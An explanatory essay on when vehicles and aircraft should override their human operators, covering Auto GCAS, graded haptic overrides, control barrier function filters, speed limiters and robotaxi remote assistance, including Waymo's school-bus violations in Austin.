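The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take control from a pilot to prevent a crash. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet, and he was less than four seconds from death when the system recovered the aircraft.

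The Air Force gave the system three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: it must not endanger the aircraft or the pilot.
2. Do not interfere: it must leave the pilot free to fly low, fight and fly in formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Auto GCAS ranks collision avoidance last, whereas the car planners described earlier rank it first. The rankings differ because a planner has to drive the car, while Auto GCAS is a backup that can safely do nothing most of the time. If it stays inactive, the pilot is no worse off than without it. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the introduction to an open-source version, explains that pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them without its protection.

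Engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort threshold to find out when an intervention would annoy them. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe the result as a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. The system has to act within that interval. Its ability to avoid false alarms mattered more than any other factor in shaping the trust of the 15 test pilots they interviewed.

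The test team first let the pilot override the recovery completely, but changed its mind after flight tests. Mark Skoog, who worked on the programme, said an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of height if the pilot overrode the recovery for 0.3 seconds, according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. In the final design, the pilot cannot roll or yaw the aircraft during a recovery but can pull up harder. The pilot can also cancel the recovery at any time by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force (about 85 newtons).

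Even the best-known example of a machine overruling its operator includes an override. The system rejects small or misdirected inputs, but the pilot can cancel it with a paddle switch, which a disoriented pilot is unlikely to press by accident. In a car, pressing the accelerator doesn't show whether the driver means to override the system or has made a mistake.

The system has a strong record. Shapiro reports that by 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* credits it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

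But the Air Force designed it for pilots who are unconscious or disoriented, so the saves are good evidence for letting a system act when the human cannot, and weaker evidence for letting it overrule someone who is alert and wants to do something else. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively.

Airliner manufacturers have been slower to adopt automatic ground collision avoidance. Aviation Today (2018) reported that neither Airbus nor Boeing planned to fit such a system soon. For small aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose a route to approval and require a manual disconnect that gives the pilot immediate control. Their team flew an experimental version for 61 hours and avoided terrain in recreations of real crashes, but found critical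 deficiencies in the software.

### How much room a car has to wait

The nuisance budget is harder to meet in a car, because drivers pass close to obstacles all the time and often steer around them late. Suppose a driver can avoid a stopped car by moving 1.8 metres sideways at a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s². This takes about 0.85 seconds at any speed, so the distance needed to steer around the car grows in proportion to speed, but braking distance grows with the square of speed.

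| Speed | Last point to stop, braking at 8 m/s² | Last point to steer around |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 7 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 12 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 24 m |

At 30 km/h, a car heading for an obstacle can wait until the driver can no longer steer around it and still brake in time to stop. If the car ignores the accelerator only from that point, it never overrules a driver who could have avoided the crash by swerving. At 100 km/h, a driver can still swerve around the obstacle long after it is too late to stop, so the car must either overrule some drivers who were about to swerve or wait until braking can only reduce the force of the impact. These figures assume a dry road and an empty adjacent lane, but they suggest that refusal is much easier to justify at low speed.

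### When the sensors are wrong

A vehicle needs accurate data to refuse the right commands. An F-16's terrain map rarely changes, but a car has to detect people and vehicles as they move. Even the F-16 system depends on other equipment. After a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system could not have acted if the mission computer that supplies its data had failed. False data is worse than missing data, which at least leaves the pilot in control. On Qantas Flight 72, false data made the computers push the nose down.

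Supporters of refusal reply that the vehicle can require independent sensors to agree before it overrules anyone. Suppose a camera and a radar each report a non-existent obstacle on one trip in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same trip about once in a million trips, and they will report the same false obstacle even less often. But if one in twenty of the camera's errors has a cause that makes the radar report the same obstacle, they will agree on a false obstacle about once in 20,000 trips. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how different the sensors are, and a second camera adds little if it sits behind the same dirty windscreen as the first.

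Requiring two sensors to agree also makes the car miss more real dangers. If each sensor independently detects 95% of real obstacles, both detect only about 90%. That may be acceptable for a backup, since a car that misses an obstacle obeys the driver, as most cars do now. Similarly, the FAA VAIL Project's version of Auto GCAS switches itself off if it cannot verify the aircraft's pitch and bank.

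Airbus's computers likewise compare several sources of flight data and drop some of the hard limits if too few agree. This is dangerous because the same failure may also confuse the human. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic, and the computers switched to a mode without stall protection. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard.

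For Level 3 cars, UNECE leaves this problem largely to the manufacturer. After a severe failure, the car may handle overrides differently from normal, provided the manufacturer declares how it will do so and a test laboratory assesses whether the driver can take over safely.

Engineers can also limit the harm a mistaken refusal can do. LeClair and colleagues recommend keeping the collision avoidance system separate from the autopilot that carries out its commands. The autopilot then turns and climbs only at its normal rates, even if the collision avoidance system commands a more violent manoeuvre. A car's software could similarly cut the power on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before braking hard or resisting the driver's steering. A parked car that wrongly refuses to move usually delays its driver by a few seconds, but a driver who cannot accelerate out of false emergency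 braking on a motorway may have a lorry close behind.

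## The case for an override that takes more effort as the danger grows

The Paris taxi obeyed a driver who had pressed the wrong pedal, and the computers on Qantas Flight 72 overruled pilots who were right. Some engineers conclude that neither the human nor the software should have absolute authority. They argue that the vehicle should resist a risky command, and that the effort needed to override it should rise with the danger and fall with evidence that the person is paying attention. A driver watching an empty motorway could cancel a gentle slowdown with a light press on the accelerator, but a driver who has just looked up from a film, with a stopped lorry ahead, would have to push much harder.

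This view assumes that people push harder when they are sure, but a driver who panics, as in Paris, pushes hard too.

### How a vehicle can resist

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turn the steering wheel at the same time, and the driver can feel what the motor is doing. Their torques (twisting forces) add up, and the total determines how far the wheel turns. In a simple version, the motor acts like a spring:

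motor torque = K × (angle the software wants − actual angle)

If the stiffness K is 0.1 newton metres per degree, holding the wheel 10 degrees from the software's target angle takes a light torque of 1 newton metre. If K is 0.5, it takes 5 newton metres, or about 26 newtons at the rim of an ordinary wheel. Software can raise K as the danger grows, but in a Level 2 car UNECE caps the force needed to override the steering at 50 newtons. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a racing-skills training system whose motor can leave the driver in full control, counteract the driver's torque to give the automation full authority, or do anything in between.

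An accelerator pedal can also push back or vibrate. Kick-down typically uses a stiff spring near the end of the pedal's travel, so the driver has to push past it and can feel when they have done so. Double confirmation, such as the double press for switching off automated lane keeping, requires a second action instead of a stronger one, but it takes longer.

Boeing has used graded resistance on its 777 airliner since 1995. If the pilot banks the aircraft beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, and if the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back to within about 30 degrees. A pilot who keeps pushing can bank further. The control column also becomes heavier to pull as the aircraft slows towards a stall. Airbus's hard limits stop the pilot at a fixed point, whereas Boeing's soft limits let the pilot feel where the danger begins and decide whether to go further. Airline pilots train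 for this, but most drivers would first feel such a limit in an emergency.

For Level 3 cars, paragraph 6.3.1 of UNECE's Regulation 157 makes the steering override depend on the driver's attention. The driver's input must exceed a threshold of force and duration, and the threshold must vary with factors that include whether the driver is attentive. A driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors, or if their head movements are directed mainly at the driving task. If the car has asked the driver to take over, taking hold of the wheel is enough to switch the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive.

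UNECE sets no figures for the threshold, and the manufacturer chooses and justifies them to the test laboratory. The paragraph covers only steering and does not require the threshold to rise with the danger. However, paragraph 6.3.6 lets the car suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision.

A driver's attention is also weak evidence that a command is right. The Paris taxi driver was driving manually and may well have been looking at the road, so a check on his gaze could have made it easier for him to override the braking.

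### A filter that stays close to the driver's command

A safety filter can also work gradually, by correcting a command early and gently instead of waiting for the last possible moment. Engineers first define a quantity h that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. They then require that h never shrink too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a set rate. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so in theory it never gets there. A function that some available command can always keep within this rule is a control barrier function. At each moment, the filter chooses the acceleration a that is closest to the driver's request a_d and obeys the rule:

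minimise (a − a_d)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a car travelling at a steady 15 m/s. The designer wants a gap of at least 1.4 seconds, so h is the gap in metres minus 1.4 times the car's own speed. The driver presses the accelerator to request an acceleration of 1 m/s², and α is 0.5 per second.

1. The buffer is h = 30 − 1.4 × 20 = 2 metres.
2. The gap is closing at 5 m/s, and any acceleration increases the gap the car needs, so dh/dt = −5 − 1.4a.
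3. The driver's request would make dh/dt = −5 − 1.4 = −6.4 m/s, which would use up the buffer in about 0.3 seconds.
4. The rule allows h to fall by no more than 0.5 × 2 = 1 m/s, so −5 − 1.4a must be at least −1. That means a can be no higher than −4/1.4, or about −2.9 m/s².
5. The permitted value closest to +1 is −2.9, so the car brakes at 2.9 m/s².

At the same speeds, the filter would not change the request if the gap were more than about 41 metres. The result also depends heavily on α. If α were 2 per second, the car would brake at only 0.7 m/s², because the filter would let the buffer shrink faster and intervene more strongly later.

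*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) adapts this method to a pilot who shares control with automation. It separates the change in h due to the pilot's input from the change due to the automation. In the example, the driver's input alone changes h at −6.4 m/s, and the filter adds 5.4 m/s to bring the total to the permitted −1 m/s.

Braking at 2.9 m/s² is a strong response to a mild danger. At their current speeds, the cars would not collide for six seconds, and steady braking of about 0.4 m/s² would prevent a collision. The filter brakes harder than that to protect the following distance, which the driver may have a good reason to shorten, such as pulling out to overtake.

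### Putting a price on the limit

A slack variable s, priced at ρ per unit as in planning software, lets the driver push through:

minimise (a − a_d)² + ρs, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh − s and s ≥ 0

Suppose the pedal measures force separately from position, so the driver can push harder without requesting more than +1 m/s², and the penalty ρ for violating the safety constraint falls as the force rises. In the example, the acceleration is a = 1 − 0.7ρ until ρ reaches about 5.5, where the car brakes at the full 2.9 m/s².

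| Force on the pedal | Price ρ | What the car does | How fast the buffer shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6 | Brakes at 2.9 m/s² | 1.0 m/s |
| Firm | 4 | Brakes at 1.8 m/s² | 2.5 m/s |
| Hard | 2 | Brakes at 0.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s |
| Maximum | 0 | Speeds up at 1 m/s² | 6.4 m/s |

A light press changes nothing because its price is above 5.5. Beyond that point, the car gives way smoothly as the driver pushes harder.

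A slack penalty that depends only on the driver's force does not make the override harder as the danger grows. If the gap were 15 metres instead of 30, the filter without slack would brake at 8.2 m/s². With a penalty of 4, the car would still brake at only 1.8 m/s², because the penalty limits how far the filter can move from the driver's request. For full braking, the penalty would have to exceed about 13. The designer therefore has to raise the penalty as the danger increases, and could raise it further when the driver is looking away from the road.

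The designer also has to decide whether the penalty for violating the safety constraint can fall to zero. If it can, a panicking driver who stamps on the accelerator gets full acceleration, as in Paris. If the penalty never falls below 4, the car in the example brakes at 1.8 m/s² or more however hard the driver pushes, so the driver cannot fully override it. Even with a graded system, the designer must choose whether to favour the driver or the software in the most dangerous situations.

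### Experiments with shared control

The early evidence came from steering. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before reaching an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2% of cases with haptic shared control and 21.2% with manual steering.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared control with traded control, a simpler kind of override. In a simulator, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h. In each automated trial, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. Under shared control, the driver and the motor both applied torque throughout. Under traded control, the motor switched off when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and began to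 re-engage after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second.

Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster with shared control than with traded control, and their peak torque on the wheel was lower. Their time to collision was also slightly longer. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. For shared control, they measured reaction time up to the moment the two torques began to conflict, and for traded control, up to the moment authority switched.

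The software always made the mistake in this experiment, so the results show that shared control can help drivers correct a car, but not whether resistance stops drivers from making a bad correction. The resistance also did not increase with the danger. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because the drivers were few, young and mostly from one university.

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, tested the opposite case, in which the software corrects the human. They recruited 83 people to drive a racing simulator and divided them into three groups. One group had a smooth filter based on a control barrier function, another had a filter that took over completely at the last moment, and the third had no filter. The researchers did not have the simulator's equations, so they trained a neural network for more than three weeks to estimate how safe each action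 would be. The smooth filter then applied this rule:

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

V is the smallest safety margin the car will have from situation x onwards if it drives as safely as possible. Q is the smallest margin if the car first takes action u and then drives as safely as possible. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the margin must remain after each step. It serves the same purpose as α in the earlier example.

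The smooth filter intervened during 30% of the driving time, compared with 20% for the last-moment filter, but its average correction was about 40% smaller. Drivers with the smooth filter left the track significantly less often than drivers without a filter and felt about as much in control. They felt significantly more in control than drivers with the last-moment filter, and the two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

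This is good evidence for correcting a driver early and gently, but weaker evidence for a graded override, because drivers could not override either filter. The researchers also warn that drivers might come to rely too much on the smooth filter. The drivers were racing in a simulator, where they faced no risk of injury.

### Speed limiters that drivers can override

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) offers evidence from real roads. It uses a digital map, a camera or both to identify the speed limit, and then warns the driver or holds the car's speed down. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) reports a British trial in which 79 people each drove a car with ISA for about six months. The system was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last.

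When the limiter was on, it reduced the throttle near the speed limit and applied the brakes if the car went more than 2% over. The accelerator vibrated if the driver pressed it well beyond what the limiter allowed. To override the limiter, the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel or used kick-down. It came back on when the driver pressed another button or slowed below the speed limit.

| Speed limit | Distance with ISA overridden | Distance over the limit before ISA | Distance over the limit with ISA on |
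|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 13.3% | 43% | 42% |
| 30 mph | 8.1% | 40% | 35% |
| 40 mph | 7.7% | 28% | 24% |
| 50 mph | 7.0% | 28% | 24% |
| 60 mph | 1.3% | 7% | 6% |
| 70 mph | 16.3% | 31% | 25% |

The distances driven over the limit understate ISA's effect, because the system let cars go slightly too fast on flat or downhill roads. The effect was clearer at high speeds. On 70 mph roads, the speed exceeded in 15% of driving fell from 78 to 74 mph. The figures for 20 mph roads are less reliable because they come from less than 1% of the total distance.

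Young drivers, men, and people who had said they intended to speed all overrode the system more than other drivers did. Private motorists overrode it slightly more than people who drove for work. Lai and colleagues concluded that the drivers who most needed the system tended to use it least. *Would those who need ISA use it* similarly found that people who admitted to enjoying speeding were less likely to turn on a voluntary system. Overriding also became more common as drivers gained experience, and it did not clearly level off.

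Drivers sometimes need to override a speed limiter. *Simulator Trials*, from the same British project, found that drivers with ISA abandoned more overtakes and pulled back in more sharply. But emergencies cannot explain most of the overriding in the field trial. Drivers overrode the system least on 60 mph roads, mostly rural roads where an overtaking driver may meet oncoming traffic, and most on 70 mph roads, where oncoming traffic has a separate carriageway. An emergency burst of speed also lasts only a few hundred metres, so such bursts could account for very little of the 16%.

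Drivers expect to override both to stay safe and to go faster. Rowe, Maurice-Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding intentions to override intelligent speed assistance prior to widespread availability*, surveyed 121 drivers, nearly all without ISA. Some of the drivers' beliefs about overriding concerned controlling the car responsibly to avoid a crash, and others concerned saving time and enjoying speed. A button or kick-down takes the same effort whatever the driver's reason. This supports making an override harder when the reason is likely to be poor, although drivers deciding to speed have far more time to think than drivers caught in emergency braking.

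The EU has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on new car models since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024. Carmakers can meet the rule with a warning sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or automatic speed control. The driver can override the system or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

American states are using stricter devices for drivers with bad records. Since 1 July 2026, judges in Virginia have been able to order a speed limiter for people convicted of reckless driving or excessive speeding (Boleman, 2026, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*). In a demonstration described in WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*, the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, but an alarm sounded and the car stayed at the speed limit.

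*A Record-Breaking Year* (2026), by Families for Safe Streets, which campaigns for these laws, reports that eight states and the District of Columbia have passed one. New York's law applies to vehicles with 16 or more speed-camera violations in a year, and the group expects it to affect about 10,000 drivers annually.

From January 2029, according to Land Line, Washington State will let drivers under its law override the limiter three times a month. This cap encourages drivers to save the override for when they need it, and using it takes no physical strength. But a driver who has used all three overrides has none left for an emergency. These laws also set the difficulty of an override by the driver's past behaviour, which is weak evidence of whether the driver is right at that moment.

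### Who is in control

A graded limit can leave a driver unsure who is in control. If the steering wheel resists, the driver may not know whether the car has detected a hazard, has made a mistake or is about to give way. In the study by George and colleagues, some drivers said that control seemed to be taken away instead of shared when the wheel pushed against them. One felt less responsible because the wheel forced certain moves. Drivers felt less understood by the car the more their torque conflicted with the motor's.

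George and colleagues recommend making interventions effortless and making it clear who has authority, which conflicts with a harder override. But the driver was always right in their experiment, so effortless intervention was bound to look best. They themselves call for tests in which the automation does better than the human, for example in emergency braking.

Designers reply that the car can show drivers what it is doing. Oh and colleagues displayed arrows whose direction and length showed how the filter was changing the steering, throttle and brakes. In the British trial, the car beeped when the driver overrode the speed limiter, and the circle around the speed limit disappeared from the display. Designers can also argue that resistance is itself a signal, because a driver feels it without looking away from the road.

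The racing experiment suggests that arrows alone don't make a filter predictable. Both filters used them, yet drivers rated the last-moment filter as significantly less predictable than having no filter. The smoothness of the corrections probably mattered more than the arrows. Oh and colleagues also caution that visual cues may change how people drive in unintended ways.

UNECE requires a Level 3 car to show whether automated lane keeping is active, with a signal that drivers can easily notice in their peripheral vision. The car must also signal an emergency manoeuvre. But UNECE's list of required indications does not include one for when the car reduces or suppresses the driver's input. A driver whose steering has no effect might therefore get no explanation, and might reasonably conclude that the steering had failed.

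Differences between cars add to the problem. UNECE, in its introduction to Regulation 171, supports a common standard for how drivers override assistance systems and what messages they receive, so that people can safely switch between makes. A graded override needs such a standard more than a simple override does, because without one, a driver in a hired car would have to find out during an emergency how hard to push.

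## The case for moving the override out of the car to remote staff

A graded override needs someone at the controls who can feel the resistance and decide whether to push through it. A robotaxi may carry only a child, or an adult who is drunk or asleep, and between trips it is empty. Some engineers and companies therefore argue that passengers should only be able to request a stop. Under this arrangement, the vehicle handles emergencies itself, and trained staff in a remote centre deal with less urgent problems, such as a blocked lane or confusing traffic cones.

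The argument for moving the override to remote staff applies to problems that last long enough for them to assess. When the car has stopped and its software can't determine whether it may continue, remote staff can decide without panic, and they aren't the ones in danger. They can't help with emergency braking, which is over before they could make sense of the camera images.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 followed this division of labour. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, in front of a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. No remote worker could have braked for her in time. The girl reported minor injuries. The NTSB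 reports that a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car could not have explained the crash to the emergency services itself.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, described a strict version of the design. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that a lorry must stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the motorway.

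Companies can also hold staff to standards they could not impose on passengers. Waymo's letter to Markey says its remote staff pass a test for each type of request and retrain every six months. They may not take phones onto the operations floor, and Waymo randomly tests 45% of them for drugs and alcohol every three months. It also logs each exchange so it can trace a bad answer.

Staff's answers can also improve the software. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that routes its staff have reviewed can serve as training data. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual fixed obstacles, and by March 2026 about 6% did. However, Motional did not say whether the total number of interactions had fallen.

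### Advice and remote driving

Six of the seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their staff give remote assistance, meaning that the vehicle keeps driving itself. Tesla's staff can also drive the car remotely. The table combines the companies' letters with figures from his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026) for the delay, which is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote centre.

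| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre, or approve one the car proposes | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited input in a set form | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
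| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path, move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 |

A Waymo car sends its question to a pool of about 70 people on duty in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Someone certified for that kind of question looks at the scene and replies, usually within seconds, then returns to the pool. The car stays in control while it waits, and Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before the reply arrives. The car can also reject a suggested path. In one case Waymo cites, a car waited to follow a path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

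Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives the public the same account. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares the staff to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them. It also notes that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide in China use remote driving instead.

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained worker in the US can move it forward at 2 mph (3 km/h), with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

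Tesla lets its remote staff take direct control of a car as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps its speed at 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this lets staff move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it. That is a real advantage if the car is blocking a junction or an ambulance.

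The speed caps matter because a remote driver sees the road after a delay. Suppose the images and commands take 0.3 seconds in total to travel, the driver takes one second to react, and the car then brakes at 5 m/s².

| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 10 mph | 5.8 m | 7.8 m |
| 30 mph | 17 m | 35 m |

At 10 mph, a remote driver who notices a post 5 metres ahead will hit it before the brakes come on, unless the car brakes by itself. Tesla told Markey that it limits speed and acceleration and checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands. Tesla did not say in the letter whether the car still brakes for obstacles by itself while a person drives it remotely.

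By October 2026, the crash reports that NHTSA collects included five Tesla crashes under remote control. The 10 mph cap limits the force of such a crash, but a car at that speed can still badly hurt someone it knocks down. Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff take control, so the crash rate is unknown.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that none of the other companies would say how often their staff intervene either, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. Its other numbers give only a loose upper limit on how often staff intervene. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week with about 70 people on duty, or roughly 340 miles for each hour a person works. If every answer took a minute and nobody was ever idle, staff could answer one request every six miles. At ten seconds an answer, they could answer one every mile, though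 the real rate may be far lower.

Markey's office also argues that if a car pulls over when it loses its connection, it must be relying on remote staff. The car does rely on them to finish some trips, but if it can pull over safely by itself, it doesn't need them to avoid a crash.

### What a passenger can ask for

Waymo passengers can press a button to request that the car pull over, and Tesla passengers can talk to remote staff over a two-way audio link. After a request to pull over, the car chooses where to stop. Braking gently from 50 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 7 seconds and 48 metres, and the car may have to drive much further to find a safe kerb. This delay is better than letting a child stop the car immediately in a motorway lane by pressing a button.

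An unnecessary request wastes a few minutes, so there is little reason to prevent someone who is drunk or very young from making one. But a request is useless if the car does not carry it out. In a case reported in January 2025, a Waymo in Arizona kept circling a car park while its passenger was on the phone to a support worker, trying to get it to stop. A stop command should therefore work even when the route-planning software has failed.

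### The Austin school bus

On 12 January 2026, a remote worker's answer led a car in Austin, Texas, to break a safety rule it had been following, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes each way, a turning lane, no central divider and a 35 mph speed limit. The weather was clear and the road was dry. Under Texas law, drivers approaching a bus that shows these signals must stop and stay stopped.

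An empty Waymo car was coming the other way, and it was the first vehicle to stop. What followed took place while the bus was still loading:

1. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane to the Waymo's right.
4. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
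5. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them crashed.

The car had stopped correctly and could have stayed there until the stop arms folded in. The person who answered was in no danger and had no reason to panic, but still wrongly overrode the car in favor of a less cautious choice.

### How a calm person gets it wrong

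The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker answered "No". Markey's office asked whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. A slow connection is an unlikely explanation because Waymo's typical delay from its American centres is 0.15 seconds each way, the car was standing still, and the stop arms were out throughout. The worker was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, which Markey's office calls risky.

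Missing context is a more plausible explanation. A driver at the scene would have watched the bus pull up and the arms swing out, whereas a remote worker joins partway through and has to work out what is happening from the car's sensors. Four vehicles had driven past the bus by the time the worker replied, which could make it look as though the signals were off. Shepardson reports that the passing traffic had also triggered the car's request, so it may have misled both the software and the person who was supposed to check it.

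Remote staff may also be working faster than they need to. Waymo measures them on speed as well as accuracy, and a typical exchange lasts only seconds. That pace suits a question about whether a passenger has left the car, but in the case of a stopped school bus, the worker could have watched for another ten seconds with almost no downside.

The car then gave the answer too much weight. Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but his office says the Austin case casts doubt on this. A car can reject a dangerous path more easily than a wrong answer to a question of fact. It can check a worker's suggested path against its own sensors and refuse to drive into a cyclist. It has less to check a factual answer against, because it asked only when its own evidence was unclear.

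The car could still weigh the remote worker's answer about the signals against what its sensors had detected. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and that remote workers always answer correctly when the signals are off but miss active signals one time in 20. In 100 such scenes, the signals are active in 90, and the worker wrongly answers "No" in 4.5 of them. The worker correctly answers "No" in the other 10. So when the answer is "No", the chance that the signals are active is 4.5/14.5, or 31%.

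A car that drives on at that point takes a large risk to save a short wait. If passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are active is below about 1%. To bring that chance down from 90% to 1%, workers would have to miss active signals less than once in 900 times. Asking a second worker would not be enough. Even if their mistakes were independent, both would miss active signals once in 400 times, and their mistakes would not be independent because both would be looking at the same images.

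These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs a remote worker's answer. But they show that a car can be right to reject the answer of a usually accurate worker when it already has strong evidence against that answer and a mistake could kill a child.

A human instruction can also go out of date while the car is following it, so the car has to keep checking whether the person who gave it would still give it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one of two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 came after a collision at a junction. The car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

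### The recall and the open investigation

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the Austin case, at first for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. The software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear the road.

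This was a ranking error like those discussed earlier. In effect, the software prioritized keeping out of the bus's way over staying still for its stop arms. Waymo corrected the order in an update that reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025, and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Remote staff are poorly placed to catch an error of this kind. Waymo's staff do not monitor the cars, so they see a problem only when a car sends a request for help. The recall report describes the software deciding on its own to proceed and mentions no such request. A remote override therefore works best when the software registers uncertainty, and staff may never get the chance to use it when the software is confident but wrong.

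The January case happened after the update. Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the remedy was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update was complete on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

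NHTSA is still investigating what caused the later incidents and has not found that the remedy failed. It has not said how many of them involved an answer from remote staff, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the agency's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. The NTSB's investigation, which began in early 2026, is also still open. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after that investigation began.

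The school district also tried a much slower kind of override by asking Waymo to stop operating near schools during pickup and drop-off until the company could show that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Koopman, a safety researcher who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, notes that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record on passing school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

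The district's request avoided most of the weaknesses of the remote worker's answer. District officials had weeks to study footage from the buses' cameras, and their request would have made the cars more cautious. If Koopman's estimate is even roughly right, a pause of a few hours each school day would have been a reasonable tradeoff.

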